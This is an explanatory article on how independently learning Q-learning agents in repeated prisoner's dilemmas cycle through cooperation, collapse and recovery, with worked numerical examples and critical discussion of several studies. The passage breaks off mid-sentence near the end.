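# Recurring cycles of cooperation, collapse and recovery among independently learning agents

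## Repeated social dilemmas, independent learners and the meaning of a cycle

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. An independent learner is an agent that adjusts its behaviour from its own payoffs and does not model how others learn. When independent learners play the same social dilemma many times, cooperation may form, hold for a while, collapse and form again, and this pattern is called a cycle of cooperation. The agents make no promises to each other, and in the simplest versions they keep no record of what the others did. Physicists who work on evolution and games study such agents to find out how cooperation can arise among self-interested individuals. Economists have the more practical concern that two pricing programs may cooperate by both keeping prices high at the customer's expense, even though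 each could gain by undercutting the other.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The standard social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Both earn R (the reward) if both cooperate, and both earn P (the punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns T (the temptation) and the cooperator earns S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Gomes and Kowalczyk (2009), in *Dynamic Analysis of Multiagent Q-learning with ǫ-greedy Exploration*, use the values 5, 3, 1 and 0, which give this table, with the row player's payoff first:

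| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player facing a cooperator earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. A player facing a defector earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns more either way, so it dominates cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. It gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3. Many authors add the condition 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5), so that taking turns exploiting each other earns the pair less than mutual cooperation.

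Some writers use "social dilemma" more loosely. *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas* (Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge, 2024) includes Chicken, where defecting against a defector is the worst outcome, and the Stag Hunt, where cooperating with a cooperator is the best. Cooperation is threatened by greed in Chicken and by fear of being the only cooperator in the Stag Hunt. The prisoner's dilemma has both problems and is the hardest case for cooperation, which is one reason cycles in it are interesting.

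Repetition can change the advice to defect, but only under certain conditions. If both players know that they will play exactly 100 rounds, round 100 is an ordinary one-round game, so both defect in it. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that this argument fails when the game has no known last round and continues after each round with probability p. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects in every later round. Cooperating throughout earns an expected total of 3/(1 − p). Defecting throughout earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + p/(1 − p). With these payoffs, cooperation does at least as well whenever p is 1/2 or more. The folk theorem, a more general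 result, shows that the repeated game has equilibria with any share of mutual cooperation from none to all.

A cooperative equilibrium in the repeated game depends on the threat of punishment, and a player who cannot remember the last round cannot punish a defection. Waltman and Kaymak (2006) therefore conclude in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* that among agents with no memory of past moves, the only equilibrium is mutual defection in every round. If such agents cooperate, even temporarily, the cause must be how they learn.

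### How an independent learner updates its estimates

Most studies of these cycles use Q-learning or a close relative of it. The agent keeps one number for each action, a running estimate of what that action is worth. These payoff estimates, or Q-values, are Q(C) for cooperation and Q(D) for defection. After playing an action a and earning a payoff r, the agent revises the estimate of that action. In the form that Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, give for an agent without a record of past moves, the rule is:

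new Q(a) = (1 − alpha) × old Q(a) + alpha × [r + gamma × max(Q(C), Q(D))]

The learning rate, alpha, is the weight an agent gives to its newest payoff. The discount factor, gamma, is the weight it gives to expected future payoffs. The agent uses its highest estimate of those future payoffs.

To choose an action, the agent usually takes the greedy one, the action with the highest current estimate, but sometimes it experiments. Under the epsilon-greedy rule it picks an action at random with probability epsilon, the exploration rate. With two actions the random pick lands on the greedy action half the time anyway, so:

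probability of the greedy action = 1 − epsilon/2

probability of the other action = epsilon/2

An epsilon of 0.2 therefore means that the agent plays its less favoured action in one round out of ten.

A few updates can change an agent's greedy action. In this example, alpha is 0.1, gamma is 0, and the payoffs are those above. The agent starts with Q(C) = 2.00 and Q(D) = 1.80. Its estimate gap, Q(C) minus Q(D), is positive, so its greedy action is to cooperate.

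| Round | Agent plays | Other plays | Payoff | Q(C) | Q(D) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 2.00 | 1.80 | +0.20 |
| 1 | C (greedy) | C | 3 | 2.10 | 1.80 | +0.30 |
| 2 | D (exploring) | C | 5 | 2.10 | 2.12 | −0.02 |
| 3 | D (greedy) | D | 1 | 2.10 | 2.01 | +0.09 |

In round 1, Q(C) rises to 0.9 × 2.00 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.10. In round 2, a single lucky experiment with defection raises Q(D) to 0.9 × 1.80 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.12, so the agent prefers to defect. In round 3, the other player defects as well, Q(D) falls to about 2.01, and the agent prefers to cooperate again. An agent with a larger gap between the two values, or a smaller alpha, would have needed more evidence to change its preference.

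Each update to an action's value multiplies the weight of that action's earlier payoffs by 1 − alpha, so old payoffs fade but do not vanish. With alpha at 0.1, it takes seven updates to cut a payoff's weight by more than half. These updates happen only when the agent plays that action, and it may play its less favoured action very rarely.

A positive gamma changes the scale of the estimates. With gamma at 0.9, a steady 3 per round is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Suppose an agent's higher estimate is Q(C) = 20. If it cooperates and earns 3, its target is 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21, and it moves the estimate a tenth of the way there, to 20.1. The future term, 18, would have been the same if the agent had defected, so even a large gamma does not let it work out that defecting now may reduce its later rewards.

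### Which estimates change, and what the agent can see

The example uses chosen-action updating, in which only the estimate of the action just played changes. In all-action updating, the agent revises every estimate each round using what each action would have earned, which requires information the simplest learner does not have. In round 1 above, defection would have earned 5, so all-action updating would have raised Q(D) to 2.12 at once, above Q(C), without the agent having to try defection. More generally, with gamma at 0, all-action updating pulls the gap Q(C) − Q(D) towards 3 − 5 = −2 whenever the other player cooperates and towards 0 − 1 = −1 whenever the other player defects. Both targets are negative, so the learner ends up preferring defection whatever the other player does.

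The word "asynchronous" has two meanings in this literature. In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao (2024), like many authors, call chosen-action updating "asynchronous" and all-action updating "synchronous". In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), "asynchronous" means that the two pricing programs do not update in the same step. This second meaning distinguishes one-at-a-time from simultaneous learning, and either can be combined with chosen-action updating.

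Agents also differ in whether they can condition their actions on what happened earlier. In its general form, Q-learning estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, where the state is whatever the designer lets the agent observe. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of state as central because it determines what the agent knows about its surroundings.

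Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, define the state as the last round's pair of moves. With four possible pairs, each agent keeps eight estimates and has 16 possible strategies, so two agents have 256 combinations. These agents can retaliate, so for suitable payoffs and discount factors mutual defection is not the only equilibrium. Another is "win-stay, lose-shift", where an agent cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise.

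Agents with no state keep only two estimates, Q(C) and Q(D). Calling them memoryless is standard but slightly misleading, because the estimates store a rough record of past payoffs. Di, Guan and colleagues (2024) use "memory" in this sense in *The Emergence of Cooperation in the well-mixed Prisoner's Dilemma*, where agents remember what each action has tended to earn but not who did what.

### Learning against other learners

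A single Q-learner's estimates converge to the true values, and its greedy action becomes the best one, if the environment's rules stay fixed, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate alpha shrinks in a suitable way. When two Q-learners play the same game, the first condition fails. What one agent earns by cooperating depends on how often the other cooperates, and that changes as the other learns. This problem is called non-stationarity.

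In Gomes and Kowalczyk's experiment, epsilon is 0.4, so each agent plays its greedy action with probability 0.8. At the start, agent 1 prefers cooperation and agent 2 prefers defection. Agent 2's average payoff is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 for defecting and 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4 for cooperating, and its estimates climb towards those values. Shortly after step 20, agent 1 finds that defection has the higher payoff and switches. Agent 2's average payoff drops to 1.8 for defecting and 0.6 for cooperating, so its estimates start to fall towards those values instead. In this case neither agent switched again, and both continued to prefer defection.

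Independent learners need not end up defecting. The argument that they must is that if the agents ever settle, each faces a fixed opponent, so the guarantee that a learner finds its best reply applies again, and the best reply is defection. Waltman and Kaymak set out this reasoning to show that it is weaker than it looks. An agent that has almost stopped exploring may never find out that defection has a higher payoff, and so may settle on cooperating. The argument also doesn't rule out that the agents never settle, in which case they may cycle.

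### Why the replicator equation predicts no cycle

Evolutionary game theory has its own account of a large population playing the prisoner's dilemma, and it leaves no room for recovery. The replicator equation describes how the share of each strategy changes when strategies that earn more than average spread and the rest shrink. Write x for the share of cooperators, and f(C) and f(D) for the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. With two strategies the equation is:

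dx/dt = x × (1 − x) × [f(C) − f(D)]

The replicator equation assumes a very large, well-mixed population, in which any two individuals are equally likely to meet. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a share x of cooperators, a cooperator earns 3x on average and a defector earns 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x. The cooperator therefore earns 1 + x less than the defector, whatever the value of x. When half the population cooperates, the share of cooperators falls at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.375 per unit of time. It keeps falling towards zero from any starting share below 1.

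This equation cannot produce a cycle in any two-strategy game with fixed payoffs, because the value of x alone determines whether x rises or falls. In a cycle, x must pass through the same value both while rising and while falling. A population of learners can do that because each agent also stores payoff estimates. At 40% cooperation, for example, cooperation may rise if Q(C) is higher than Q(D) and fall if Q(D) is higher.

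Di and colleagues encountered a limit of the averaged description when they extended a replicator-type equation with the two estimates of a typical agent. The equation tracked their simulation of 10,000 agents well through the collapse of cooperation, but it then predicted that cooperators would almost disappear, whereas cooperation recovered in the simulation.

### Four patterns that go by the name of cycle

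Researchers use "cycle" and "oscillation" for several different things, and a short plot of cooperation over time may not be enough to tell them apart.

In the strictest sense, a cycle is a limit cycle, a closed loop to which a system without noise returns after small disturbances. For example, cooperation in a noiseless model might climb from 0.1 to 0.7 and fall back every 100 rounds. If a disturbance pushes it up to 0.75, it drifts back to the same loop, with the same range and period, because the model's rules alone determine them.

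A recurring cycle in a simulation does not necessarily reflect a limit cycle in the underlying dynamics. In Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations, two Q-learners go through "unpredictable but recurrent cycles" of cooperation and defection. They then replaced the random process with its smooth average in continuous time and started both agents with equal estimates. This smooth system settled at a single point. When exploration is rare enough, that can be a point where Q(C) equals Q(D) and the agents cooperate between half and all of the time. The cycles in the simulation therefore do not correspond to a limit cycle of the symmetric model. Without the assumption of equal estimates, the smooth system is harder to characterize, and its motion is chaotic for some settings.

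A noise-sustained oscillation has a recognisable period but would die out without random disturbances. For learning agents, these disturbances come from random exploration and from chance in who meets whom. Reducing the noise helps distinguish this from a limit cycle, because a noise-sustained oscillation shrinks with the noise while a limit cycle keeps roughly its full size. Meylahn and Schäfer cite a 2011 study by Galla in which randomness induces cycles between cooperation and defection. Its agents learn to choose among always cooperating, always defecting and tit for tat, the strategy that copies the opponent's last move.

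Irregular switching between long-lived states has no period. Cooperation might last 300 rounds, then defection 4,000, then cooperation 50. The two Q-learners in *Learned Collusion* (2023) behave like this, moving between cooperative phases, disorganised phases in which the gap hovers near zero, and defection traps. These traps are long stretches of mutual defection that single explorations do not end. Cycle length makes little sense as a measure of such a process. Meylahn and Schäfer, whose agents also keep moving between strategies, use a better one, the share of time the agents spend in each combination of strategies.

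The last pattern is a single rise and fall in cooperation that never repeats. Agents start with high estimates of the value of cooperation, try it, learn that defection has a higher payoff, and keep defecting. A long enough run shows that this is a transient rather than a cycle.

Some transients repeat for long enough to look like lasting cycles. Xu and Zhao describe one in a pricing game without exploration. The agents undercut each other step by step, both rebound to higher prices, and then start undercutting again. Each joint rebound leaves the estimated payoff of some low price strictly lower than before, and nothing raises it again, so the movement eventually stops. Repeated actions are therefore weak evidence of a lasting cycle, which also requires the payoff estimates to return to their earlier values. Even a pattern that restores the estimates may end after a very long time, so its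 long-run stability needs separate proof.

The cycle in Di and colleagues' population is closest to the noise-sustained kind, because chance plays some part in each recovery, but it does not fit any of these categories neatly. It looks far more regular than irregular switching, and it is not a limit cycle of the averaged equations, because those equations do not return to cooperation.

### How an average hides a cycle

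Many papers report a single cooperation rate for each setting, which can hide a cycle. In one hypothetical population, 40% of agents cooperate in every round. In another, the rate alternates between 72% for 50 rounds and 8% for the next 50. Both populations have a mean cooperation rate of 40%, but the standard deviation over time is 0 in the first and 32 percentage points in the second.

The difference would show in the agents' earnings. With the payoffs used above and random meetings, the average payoff at cooperation level x is 1 + 3x − x². The steady population earns 2.04 per round. The alternating one earns about 2.64 in good stretches and 1.23 in bad ones, or 1.94 overall.

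Averaging over separate runs can also hide cycles. If 20 runs all cycle out of step with one another, their mean is nearly flat, and a reader would mistake it for stable partial cooperation. A mean of 0.4 could also come from runs that never cycle, half of them stuck at 0.8 and half at zero. Gomes and Kowalczyk plotted medians over 5,000 runs, which could have hidden cycles in the same way, but they also showed an individual run of the prisoner's dilemma that followed the same trend. Di and colleagues' map of cooperation across payoff settings shows averages over 1,000 steps and 20 runs. On its own, the map suggests that the populations settled at a fairly high level of cooperation. The large periodic swings are visible only in the plot of cooperation over time.

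## The phases of one cycle in a population of ten thousand learners

In Di and colleagues' simulation of 10,000 learners, cooperation forms, collapses and forms again in little more than 100 rounds, which is short enough to follow individual agents through a whole cycle. They posted the work as a preprint in February 2024, and no journal appears to have published it.

### The simulation

The agents play a prisoner's dilemma with simplified payoffs. Mutual cooperation earns each player R = 1 and mutual defection earns each P = 0. A lone defector earns T = b, where b is greater than 1, and a lone cooperator earns S = −c, where c is zero or more. The value of b sets the temptation to defect, and c is the amount a player loses by cooperating with a defector.

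Each agent keeps two estimates, Q(C) and Q(D), and uses the Q-learning rule given earlier, with gamma at 0, to update only the estimate for the action it chose. Agents choose by the epsilon-greedy rule, for which Di and colleagues give a typical epsilon of 1% to 5%, and all update in the same round. They cannot tell partners apart and never see anyone else's payoff. The researchers call this "experiential decision-making" and describe it as a blend of Q-learning and the multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler who must learn by trial which slot machine pays best.

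In the main runs, every agent plays every other agent in every round and receives the average payoff. Suppose a share x of the population cooperates. A cooperator earns 1 from each cooperator it meets and −c from each defector, for an average of x − c(1 − x). A defector earns b from each cooperator and nothing from other defectors, for an average of bx. All cooperators in a round therefore earn practically the same amount, as do all defectors, so an agent's payoff reflects how many others cooperated. The cycles disappear when agents meet too few partners for their payoffs to reflect this.

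The run starts with half the agents cooperating and all estimates at zero. After an initial period, the cooperation rate settles into regular, large swings.

### From emergence to disorder

The cycle that Di and colleagues describe in detail starts at round 3019. They put its end at round 3120 in the text and at 3136 in the figure captions, so it lasts 101 or 117 rounds. To divide it into phases, they track the average estimate gap among the agents whose greedy action at round 3019 was to cooperate. An agent stays in this group even after it starts to defect.

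| Phase | Average gap, Q(C) − Q(D), of the initial cooperators | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence point | Close to zero, then suddenly positive | Jumps to 72% |
| Stabilisation | Positive; widens to a peak, then narrows | Changes little |
| Decline | Falls fast and turns negative | Collapses |
| Disorder | Fluctuates around zero | Low, with short-lived bursts |

Just before the emergence point, almost every agent has two nearly equal estimates. Then, in a single round, 72% of them cooperate. Payoffs jump for everyone, and each agent raises its estimate for the action it just played. With illustrative values of alpha = 0.1, b = 1.2 and c = 0, an agent whose estimates are both 0.10 earns 0.72 if it cooperates, which raises Q(C) to 0.162, or 0.864 if it defects, which raises Q(D) to 0.176. Either way, the action it played now has the higher estimate, so it plays that action again.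 The population therefore splits at random into cooperators and defectors.

During the stabilisation phase, a cooperator keeps earning about 0.72 a round, and Q(C) climbs to that level and stops there. Q(D) changes only in the rare rounds when the agent explores, but the agent earns more than 0.72 in each of them, which raises Q(D). The gap between Q(C) and Q(D) therefore widens while Q(C) is still climbing and narrows afterwards. The cooperation rate hardly moves, because a greedy agent acts the same with a gap of 0.05 as with a gap of 0.5.

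The size of the gap does affect how much disturbance the population can absorb. *The coupling effect between the environment and strategies drives the emergence* (Di, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives direct evidence from an earlier model with the same learning rule. In that model, 60 agents learn in a group that succeeds only if at least 70% of them cooperate. Everyone earns −1 if the group fails. If it succeeds, defectors earn 1 and cooperators earn 0.8. In one run, cooperation formed at round 689. Around round 820, a burst of simultaneous exploration briefly disrupted the group, but cooperation soon returned to 73%. At that point every agent had a gap of at least 0.5, whichever action it favoured. By round 1080 the mean gap had shrunk to 0.70 and nine agents had gaps under 0.3. Those agents switched first, and at round 1081 the whole group fell into disorder, with no prior warning in the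 cooperation rate.

In the population of 10,000, the decline also starts with the agents whose gaps are smallest. Luck strongly affects when an agent switches to defection. Among the initial cooperators, Agent 60 switched before the decline phase began, while Agent 1 kept cooperating until the disorder phase. They had the same learning rule and faced the same population, and differed only in when they happened to explore.

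Each switch to defection slightly lowers everyone else's payoff. For agents that still cooperate, Q(C) starts to fall while exploration keeps raising Q(D), so the gap narrows. More agents switch, and payoffs fall further. An early switcher such as Agent 60 does well at first, and its Q(D) rises. Then the cooperators it was exploiting start to defect too. Because Agent 60 now defects in nearly every round, its Q(D) drops quickly while its Q(C) barely changes, until the two are equal.

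Agent 0 happened to be defecting at round 3019, so its Q(D) rose towards 0.72b. When it occasionally tried cooperating, it earned less, so it had no reason to switch. Di and colleagues describe the estimates of such agents as relatively stable, though a defector's payoff must also fall when the others stop cooperating.

By the disorder phase, both of an agent's estimates are higher than the current payoff from either action. Whichever action it plays, the payoff is lower than expected, so the estimate for that action drops and the other action becomes the greedy one. The agent alternates between the two, and its estimates fall in a sawtooth pattern. Small bursts of order appear but soon collapse because too few agents cooperate in them. Then many agents switch from defecting to cooperating in the same round, payoffs jump, and the next cycle begins. Such a phase need not end in recovery, since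 the pairs of learners in *Learned Collusion* may drop from it into a defection trap.

### The gap across the whole population

The average over initial cooperators leaves out the defectors, so Di and colleagues also compute the absolute gap, |Q(C) − Q(D)|, for every agent and take its mean and standard deviation across the population. They liken this gap to an agent's confidence in its current action, so the standard deviation measures how unevenly that confidence is spread.

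The mean and standard deviation both rise from near zero after the emergence point. The mean peaks at about the time the cooperators' Q(C) levels off, then falls through the rest of the stabilisation phase. It falls faster in the decline, when the standard deviation also falls. When disorder begins, the mean is about 0.15 and the standard deviation about 0.13. Both are close to zero at the next emergence point.

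A gap of 0.15 between an agent's Q-values still takes several bad rounds to reverse. Suppose an agent has Q(D) = 0.30 and Q(C) = 0.15, alpha is 0.1, and defecting earns it nothing. It needs seven such rounds before it prefers to cooperate. If its Q(C) were 0.29, one round would be enough. So at the start of disorder some agents still need several bad rounds to change their preferred action, whereas at the emergence point a single bad round can change almost any agent's preference.

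To find out whether this cycle was typical, Di and colleagues recorded the mean and standard deviation at four points of every cycle over 3,000 rounds: the emergence, the peak of the gap, the start of the decline and the start of disorder. The same pattern appeared throughout those rounds, which contained 25 to 30 cycles if the others were about as long as this one.

This is good evidence that gaps are tiny whenever cooperation emerges, but weaker evidence that tiny gaps cause cooperation. The check covers only rounds in which cooperation emerged, so it doesn't show how often gaps become just as small without cooperation following. The absolute gap also doesn't distinguish committed cooperators from committed defectors, so it can't be used to predict how many agents will cooperate.

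### Equations that track the collapse and miss the recovery

Di and colleagues also tried to reproduce the cycle without simulating every agent. They wrote equations for the cooperation rate x and for the two estimates of an average initial cooperator:

change in x = k × x × (1 − x) × [Q(C) − Q(D)]

change in Q(C) = alpha × w(C) × [x − Q(C)]

change in Q(D) = alpha × w(D) × [bx − Q(D)]

The first has the form of the replicator equation, but with the estimate gap in place of the difference in payoffs, and with a constant k that sets the speed. The other two move each estimate towards what its action currently earns. The weights w(C) and w(D) are the frequencies with which the agent plays each action: 1 − epsilon for the greedy one, epsilon for the other, and 1/2 each if the estimates are equal. (If exploring means picking at random between the two actions, as in the authors' formula for the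 choice rule, the less favoured action should come up with probability epsilon/2, so the equations make the agent try it twice as often.)

Because the first equation uses the gap, cooperation can hold steady or even grow while defectors earn more, which the ordinary replicator equation does not allow. The solution closely follows the simulated estimates through the stabilisation and decline phases and reproduces the sawtooth fall at the start of disorder. It does not reproduce the recovery, and the cooperators almost disappear.

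An appendix to the paper derives this result. At the start of disorder, the average agent has equal estimates and plays each action half the time. Over the next few rounds, Q(C) is updated with payoffs of x, the cooperation rate, and Q(D) with payoffs of bx. The difference Q(C) − Q(D) becomes 0.5 × alpha × (1 − b) times a weighted sum of recent cooperation rates. Since b is greater than 1, this difference is negative and x falls. The same reasoning applies to the few rounds after that, and x keeps falling to zero.

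The paper concludes from this failure that mean-field theory, which replaces individuals with averages, cannot explain how cooperation emerges. That seems too strong. The factor x × (1 − x) comes from models in which strategies spread by copying or reproduction, so a rare strategy can only grow slowly. With x at 1%, a gap of +0.05 and k at 1, the first equation raises cooperation by a twentieth of a percentage point in a round. But the simulated agents do not copy anyone. If all 10,000 of them had a gap of +0.05, nearly all would cooperate in the next round. Because the equations rule out a sudden recovery, their failure is little evidence against averaging in general. A description that followed the whole distribution of gaps, rather than one typical agent, might well reproduce the jump.

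### Did the agents switch together?

Di and colleagues attribute the recovery to synchrony. During the disorder phase, agents alternate between the two actions, and more and more of them do so in step, until most switch to cooperation at once. The evidence for this is indirect and consists of the tiny gaps at each emergence point, diagrams of individual agents' actions in each round, and the jump in the cooperation rate.

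That jump is too large to have happened by chance, so something must be aligning the agents' choices. If each of the 10,000 agents decided by an independent coin toss, the cooperation rate would have a standard deviation of half a percentage point around 50%, and a rate of 72% would be 44 standard deviations above the mean.

In the group of 60 agents, by contrast, if each agent decides by tossing a coin, 42 or more (the 70% the group needs) will cooperate about once in 750 rounds. In the run described above, it took 689. Di and colleagues explain the start of cooperation in that smaller model as a lucky result of random exploration, and these figures support that explanation. It doesn't apply to the larger population, even though the learning rule is the same.

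A likely cause of the synchrony is that all defectors receive nearly the same payoff in each round. If each agent's estimates start out nearly equal to each other and close to those of other agents, the agents will lower Q(D) by similar amounts and reach the switching point at about the same time.

### What changes when cooperating has a cost

The averaged equations simplify a cooperator's payoff to x, although the payoffs of the game give x − c(1 − x). The two agree only if c = 0 or everyone cooperates. When c = 0, a player who meets a defector earns nothing whether it cooperates or defects, so defection is only weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than cooperation and is better only against a cooperator. This is a borderline case of the prisoner's dilemma, which normally requires P to be greater than S.

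The table gives the payoffs for b = 1.2, with no cost and with a cost of 0.2.

| Cooperation rate | Defector | Cooperator, c = 0 | Cooperator, c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 0.864 | 0.720 | 0.664 |
| 50% | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 10% | 0.120 | 0.100 | −0.080 |
| 1% | 0.012 | 0.010 | −0.188 |

A central argument of the paper is that defection loses its payoff advantage as cooperation declines. This holds when c is 0, where the advantage shrinks from 0.144 to 0.002, but when c is 0.2 the advantage is 0.2 in every row. The advantage equals (b − 1)x + c(1 − x), which approaches c as cooperators disappear, so if c is larger than b − 1, the advantage grows as cooperation declines. The estimates can still cross in that case. This happens because a defecting agent's Q(D) falls while its Q(C) stays at an outdated, higher value, not because the better-paying action has changed.

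A cost can also stop the cycles. With c at 0, no payoff is negative, so Q(C) cannot fall below zero. With c at 0.2, cooperating earns a negative payoff whenever fewer than one agent in six cooperates, while Q(D) stays at zero or above because defecting never earns a negative payoff. An agent whose Q(C) has turned negative therefore prefers to defect, and occasionally trying cooperation keeps its Q(C) negative as long as cooperation remains rare. Once most agents reach this state, the population is in a defection trap. To recover, they would have to switch to cooperation together before then.

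It is not entirely clear which case the displayed cycle belongs to, because Di and colleagues identify its b and c only by a red circle on their heat map of average cooperation and do not state its alpha or epsilon. The value of c was probably zero or very small, since they describe the payoffs in the simulation as x and bx, and equations without c fit the run closely.

For c above zero, where mutual defection is a strict equilibrium (a player who changes alone does worse), they report that average cooperation stays far above zero, but give no figures. So a cost doesn't necessarily destroy cooperation. The heat map contains only averages, so it doesn't show whether these populations go through the same phases. The 60-agent model doesn't show this either, because its cooperators incur the cost (c = 0.2) only when the group succeeds, which means cooperating has no cost when cooperation is rare.

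### Whether one mechanism explains all cooperation

Di and colleagues suggest from their simulation that every known mechanism behind the evolution of cooperation originates in a "coupling", or two-way link, between an individual's behaviour and the group's. In the simulation, an agent's earnings depend on how many others cooperate, and its memory of those earnings determines whether it cooperates next. On this view, direct reciprocity couples two partners who keep meeting, and indirect reciprocity couples an individual to a group that may return its help later. Kin selection couples relatives through their genes, environmental feedback couples users of a shared resource, and group selection favours the groups in which such links have formed.

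The simulation tests none of these other mechanisms, and the link between payoffs and the cooperation rate is too common to explain much by itself. The same link exists in the ordinary replicator equation, where cooperators die out, and in a population that used all-action updating, which would also end up defecting. Cooperation recovers in this simulation because each agent updates its estimate of an action only when it plays that action, so the estimate stays out of date until then.

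The link is also extremely weak for any one agent. When one agent out of 10,000 switches to defection, everyone else's average payoff falls by only about 0.0001, while the defector earns an extra 0.144 a round in the first row of the table, where c is 0. Its defection has almost no effect on what it earns later, although Di and colleagues illustrate the link with the saying "you reap what you sow". They write that the conflict between individual and group interests is "comprehensively resolved", but an agent in this population can still gain by defecting whenever others cooperate, and it cooperates for a while only because it has not yet learned this.

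Kin selection fits the scheme poorly for another reason. An animal that dies protecting its siblings receives no later payoff to learn from. The behaviour spreads because the siblings carry copies of the same genes. This has little in common with the way agents adjust their estimates to a changing cooperation rate, though it could also be called a coupling.

Populations can also reach cooperation without cycling. In *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (2020), an agent that reconsiders its behaviour tries each action k times, each time against a new opponent, and adopts the one with the higher average payoff. Defection takes over if k is 1, but if k is greater than 1, the population has a stable state with cooperation between 28% and 50%.

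With the payoffs used in this section and c below 1, the extra trial helps cooperation spread. Suppose only a small share x of the population cooperates. An agent that tries each action twice has a chance of almost 2x of meeting a cooperator while it is cooperating, and its trials of defection will probably meet only defectors and earn nothing. Cooperation therefore looks better to a share of almost 2x of the agents that reconsider, so it spreads. With one trial of each action, that share is x(1 − x), which is less than x, so cooperation shrinks. These agents don't need running estimates and don't have to switch together.

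The physicists Alexandre Morozov and Alexander Feigel found that cooperation can also emerge without special rules or genetic ties if a player's strategy depends on who the opponent is (Rutgers University, 2026). That cannot be what happens among 10,000 agents who cannot tell their partners apart. The term "coupling" could be stretched to cover this case too, but it would then describe any game in which players affect each other's payoffs, including games in which cooperation dies out.

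## Why cooperation collapses: payoff estimates updated at unequal speeds

In the population of 10,000, cooperation began to decline once the agents' estimated payoff from defection had caught up with their estimated payoff from cooperation. Banchio and Mantegazza use a model of two epsilon-greedy learners to explain why this happens and why the defection that follows does not last. With only two agents, most of the steps can be worked out by hand.

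### The argument in four steps

Under chosen-action updating, an agent updates its estimate for the greedy action in a fraction 1 − epsilon/2 of rounds and its estimate for the other action in a fraction epsilon/2. With epsilon at 0.2, it updates the greedy action's estimate nine times as often as the other. Gomes and Kowalczyk had already built this difference into their equations.

Now suppose both agents prefer to cooperate. Occasionally, one of them tries defecting against a cooperator and earns T, the highest payoff in the game. Only these trials can raise its Q(D), so Q(D) rises slowly, but it eventually overtakes Q(C) because T is greater than R.

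One agent comes to prefer defection first and starts to defect in nearly every round. The other still prefers to cooperate, so it now earns the sucker's payoff almost every time. Its Q(C) falls at the fast rate, and soon it prefers to defect too.

Both agents then earn P, the payoff for mutual defection. Defection has become their greedy action, so Q(D) now falls at the fast rate. Q(C) stays close to the value it had when both were cooperating, because neither agent cooperates often enough to learn how low the payoff is for cooperating with a defector. Q(D) soon drops below Q(C), and both agents go back to cooperating.

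### One collapse in numbers

Take a prisoner's dilemma that pays each agent 1 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect. A lone defector earns 1.25 and a lone cooperator earns 0. Defecting always earns exactly 0.25 more than cooperating, whatever the other agent does. Let epsilon be 0.1, alpha 0.05 and gamma 0. Each agent then plays its greedy action 95% of the time, and the average payoffs are:

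| | Other prefers to cooperate | Other prefers to defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| **Defect** | 1.20 | 0.30 |

Both agents start with Q(C) at 0.95, which is what cooperating earns while both prefer it, and Q(D) at 0.30, which is what defecting earns after a long spell of mutual defection. On average Q(C) stays where it is. Q(D) climbs towards 1.20, closing a fraction alpha × epsilon/2 = 0.0025 of the remaining distance per round:

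Q(D) after t rounds = 1.20 − 0.90 × e^(−0.0025t)

This reaches 0.95 at t = ln(3.6)/0.0025, or about 512 rounds. The agent will have tried defection only about 26 times by then. In an actual run, the crossing would probably come sooner because the estimates move in jumps. For example, a single experiment by the other agent cuts Q(C) from 0.95 to about 0.90.

The collapse itself can be over in a few rounds. Here is one possible course of events, starting when both agents, A and B, have a Q(D) of 0.940:

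| Round | A plays | B plays | A's Q(C) | A's Q(D) | B's Q(C) | B's Q(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.950 | 0.940 | 0.950 | 0.940 |
| 1 | D (exploring) | C | 0.950 | 0.956 | 0.903 | 0.940 |
| 2 | D | D | 0.950 | 0.920 | 0.903 | 0.906 |
| 3 | C | D | 0.903 | 0.920 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| 4 | D | D | 0.903 | 0.887 | 0.903 | 0.889 |
| 5 | C | C | 0.907 | 0.887 | 0.907 | 0.889 |

One experiment in round 1 leads both agents to defect, A because it earned 1.25 and B because it earned nothing. Agent A returns to cooperation too early, in round 3, which lowers its Q(C). By the end of round 4 both agents prefer to cooperate again.

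How quickly B follows A into defection depends on the gap between B's payoff estimates. If B's Q(D) had been 0.80 at the start, B would have cooperated for four rounds at a payoff of zero before switching. Over those rounds, A's Q(D) would have risen to almost 1.00, so A would also have taken longer to stop defecting.

### Averaging out the noise

To derive their smooth version of this process, Banchio and Mantegazza imagine the agents playing n times as often while each update is only 1/n as large. As n grows, the lucky and unlucky rounds cancel out, by the law of large numbers, and the jagged path of the estimates approaches a smooth one driven by average payoffs. In the example, while both agents prefer to cooperate, the smooth path follows:

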